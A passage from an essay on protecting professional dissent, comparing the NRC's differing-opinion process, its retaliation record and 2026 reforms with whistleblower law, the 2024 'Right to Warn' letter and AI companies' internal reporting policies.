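| Screening | Program manager and director of enforcement | 10 |
| Attempt at an informal solution | Program manager, filer and decision-maker | 10 |
| Appointing a panel | The same people and the director of enforcement | 10 |
| Panel report | Normally three experts, one from the filer's list | 75 |
| Decision | Head of the office or region responsible | 30 |
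| Appeal, for employees but not contractors | The agency's top career manager, or the commissioners | 77 |

The steps before the appeal add up to 135 business days, or about six months. Panel members could not have authority over the filer and, where possible, had to be people who had not helped form the disputed position. They were supposed to ignore the filer's qualifications and motives. A panel of engineers can assess an engineering claim directly, but judges cannot easily do so, which is why courts often consider a speaker's expertise.

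The panel's conclusions did not bind the decision-maker, and filers had to keep doing their assigned work even if they lost. When a case closed, the filer could ask the agency to publish the file. Managers decided whether to publish it and what to remove, including the filer's name on request.

The directive forbade managers and colleagues to retaliate, and a filing could not count against anyone in a performance review. An employee who suffered retaliation could file a grievance, go to the inspector general or bring a whistleblower complaint. A whistleblower complaint is subject to the legal tests that the procedure otherwise avoids.

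### One filing among 63

On October 6, 2008, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employee named Architzel filed an objection to how the agency planned to close a long-running safety issue, according to the document list in the NRC's *FOIA/PA-2010-0149* (2010). The issue was whether debris from a broken pipe could clog the strainers through which a reactor's emergency pumps recirculate cooling water. A panel reported on the objection in March 2009. Architzel appealed, and the agency's top career manager decided the appeal in November, 13 months after the filing. The papers became public on June 1, 2010, as the NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010).

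In a 2025 report to Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted 63 differing professional opinions since 2008. Employees appealed 25 of the decisions, and only one appeal changed the outcome. This could mean either that the first reviews were nearly always right or that senior managers rarely overruled their colleagues. The figures also don't show how often filers persuaded the first decision-maker.

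The slow pace mattered most when the disputed risk was temporary. After an emergency diesel generator exploded at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, the owner asked to keep the reactor running for up to 62 days with only one emergency diesel generator available. The NRC agreed, and at least one staff member filed an objection (Lochbaum 2017, *NRC's Decision Making*). A review that took 135 business days would have ended about four months after the 62 days ran out. The non-concurrence process is a better model for AI releases because it lets people object before managers decide.

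### What happened to people who objected

Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes an NRC survey of employees who had filed formal objections. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. Some of the poor reviews may have been deserved, but the inspector general's office substantiated several of the complaints about them.

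A later internal study, released with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that fear of reprisal might stop staff from raising concerns, but it did not find conclusive evidence that reprisal was pervasive. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, drew a harsher conclusion in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, noting that every 2016 respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion reported a negative consequence. But so few people had filed that the NRC withheld the numbers to protect their identities, and there may have been only one such respondent.

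The same group's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of NRC staff were willing to raise a safety concern through the program. Whatever the true rate of retaliation, most staff did not trust the written ban on it to protect them.

### Faster reviews and no appeal

In 2024 Congress told the NRC to make sure that a differing opinion affected decisions and schedules in proportion to its safety significance. In a 2025 report, the agency announced that it was abolishing appeals, saying that one changed outcome in 25 appeals did not justify the cost. Reviewers now rate the significance of each issue. They record and close issues of low significance, examine those of medium significance, and transfer the most serious to other procedures.

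Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that since March 2026 the NRC has aimed to finish a review in 11 to 21 business days. Reviewers are supposed to work on nothing else during that time. Mike King, the agency's top career manager, said that staff use the two formal processes about ten times a year or less, and that many of the issues "are not all that safety significant".

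A three-week review would have been much more useful at Palo Verde. But the new rating system can settle the question in dispute. If an employee thinks that colleagues underestimate a risk, those colleagues may rate it low and close the file, and the employee can no longer appeal. The fact that only one appeal succeeded is also weaker evidence against appeals than the NRC suggests, because if that appeal corrected a serious safety mistake, it could have justified hearing the other 24.

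People outside the agency, such as legislators, can also use dissents to learn where its experts disagreed, even if the dissents changed nothing inside it. In September 2026 Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC for every differing opinion and non-concurrence about its current overhaul of nuclear regulation, along with managers' replies. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), covers 27 planned sets of rule changes.

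### Reporting that someone suppressed an opinion

Section 110 of the *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act*, which Congress passed in 2012, protects federal employees who disclose improper censorship of research. A Senate committee had heard that they might face retaliation for such disclosures, according to a passage reproduced in Cause of Action's *From MSPB Watch, an insight into the WPEA*. The Act defines censorship as "any effort to distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information" (quoted in Zuckerman Law's *Trump Administration's Preliminary Gag Policy at the EPA is Unlawful*). The protection covers most scientists in the executive branch, according to the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Federal Scientist Whistleblowing Fact Sheet*.

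The Act protects a report that an opinion was censored, but not the opinion itself. Suppose a government geologist writes that a dam has a 10% chance of failing next spring, and a manager deletes the sentence before publication. The geologist can report the deletion. If the manager had published the estimate beside a lower one and explained why the lower one was better, there would be no suppression to report.

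Anyone can check a deletion by comparing drafts, so it is easier to prove than a forecast. But the employee must also reasonably believe that the censorship is causing, or will cause, a breach of law, a danger to the public or another listed wrong. The forecast therefore still matters, because whether deleting the sentence endangers people downstream depends on whether the 10% estimate was reasonable.

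The provision does not cover private AI companies. A researcher whose manager removed bad test results from a safety report would have to rely on a different law, such as California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI employees published the "Right to Warn" letter. They wanted protection that did not depend on finding a violation. A few weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

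The signers asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to use contracts or employees' shares to prevent criticism about risks;
- to provide an anonymous way to take "risk-related concerns" to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- to let staff raise such concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

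The letter does not define "risk-related concerns", but its examples range from misinformation to the loss of control over AI and human extinction. Most of these are predictions, so predictions would qualify. The signers did not ask that a concern have a factual basis, so Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction would qualify as it stands.

The signers asked for a right to speak and a channel for doing so, but not for a panel that must examine the concern or a manager who must answer it in writing. NRC staff already had both of these protections.

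### What AI companies promise

AI companies have granted parts of the request. OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements in 2024, and that October it published a policy on raising concerns that bans retaliation and offers a hotline for anonymous reports. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing dangerous models, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the code, company policy or the law. California's AI law also requires the largest developers to send a monthly update to each person who reports a danger through the developer's anonymous internal channel.

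These promises cover forecasts unevenly. Where a company protects reports of possible violations, an employee who predicts harm from a lawful release must first find a rule that the release would break. Anthropic's non-disparagement promise is broader because it covers safety concerns, which plainly include a forecast of disaster. But it restricts only what Anthropic puts in its agreements, and does not guarantee that an employee who criticizes the company in public will keep their job.

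An employee would have difficulty enforcing most of these policies. In 1985, in a case against the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, New Jersey's highest court held that promises in a staff manual can bind an employer. But an employer can avoid this with a clear and prominent disclaimer, and it can also rewrite its policies. A release from a non-disparagement agreement is more dependable, because a former employee can use it as a defense if the company sues.

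### Should an opinion need any other justification?

The main advantage of protecting opinion itself is that employees can speak before they know whether the law would protect them. The AI engineer could object to the March release on the day the company scheduled it, without first working out whether "reckless" conveys information or whether an escape is "likely". Someone still has to sort the objections, as the NRC does when it screens them, but a program manager can do that within days, while a court usually does it after the employee has lost a job.

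The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year and receives very few formal dissents, which suggests that companies would not receive an unmanageable number of objections. But fear of reprisal may partly explain the low number, and an AI company whose staff doubt its whole purpose could receive many more. According to Harrison's *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (2018), the Federal Aviation Administration limits non-concurrence to serious operational or legal concerns and substantive flaws in the process. The NRC managers Harrison interviewed rejected such limits and thought the programs were worth having even if no filing ever changed a decision.

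Harrison's interviewees also largely agreed that the resources spent on a filing should match the importance of the issues it raises. This is a good reason to review minor objections briefly, but not to let managers punish the people who make them. The NRC also refuses to reconsider an issue without significant new information. The same rule would stop an AI employee from filing the same general fear before every release.

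Managers may also worry about losing authority. The NRC's rules mostly prevent this, because the panel only advises and the dissenter must carry out the decision. An objection under these rules does not stop anything by itself, so it would not bring the "chaos" that the judges feared in Dr. Pierce's case. The problem is harder when a company no longer trusts a senior leader to run a project they openly oppose. The NRC excludes commissioners and certain policy-making appointees from its procedure, and an AI company could reasonably exclude its top executives.

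Weak enforcement is the most serious objection, and the NRC surveys support it. A company that adopted the same procedure voluntarily would probably protect its staff even less, because they would lack the other remedies that federal employees have. Legislators could fix this by forbidding employers to punish anyone for a sincere filing, whatever its content, while still letting them dismiss people for unrelated reasons.

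Even without such a law, a formal filing gives the employee dated proof that particular managers knew of the warning. Anastasiou lacked such proof in his case against Western Union. If the employee later goes to a regulator or the press, the filing can also show that the company heard the concern first.
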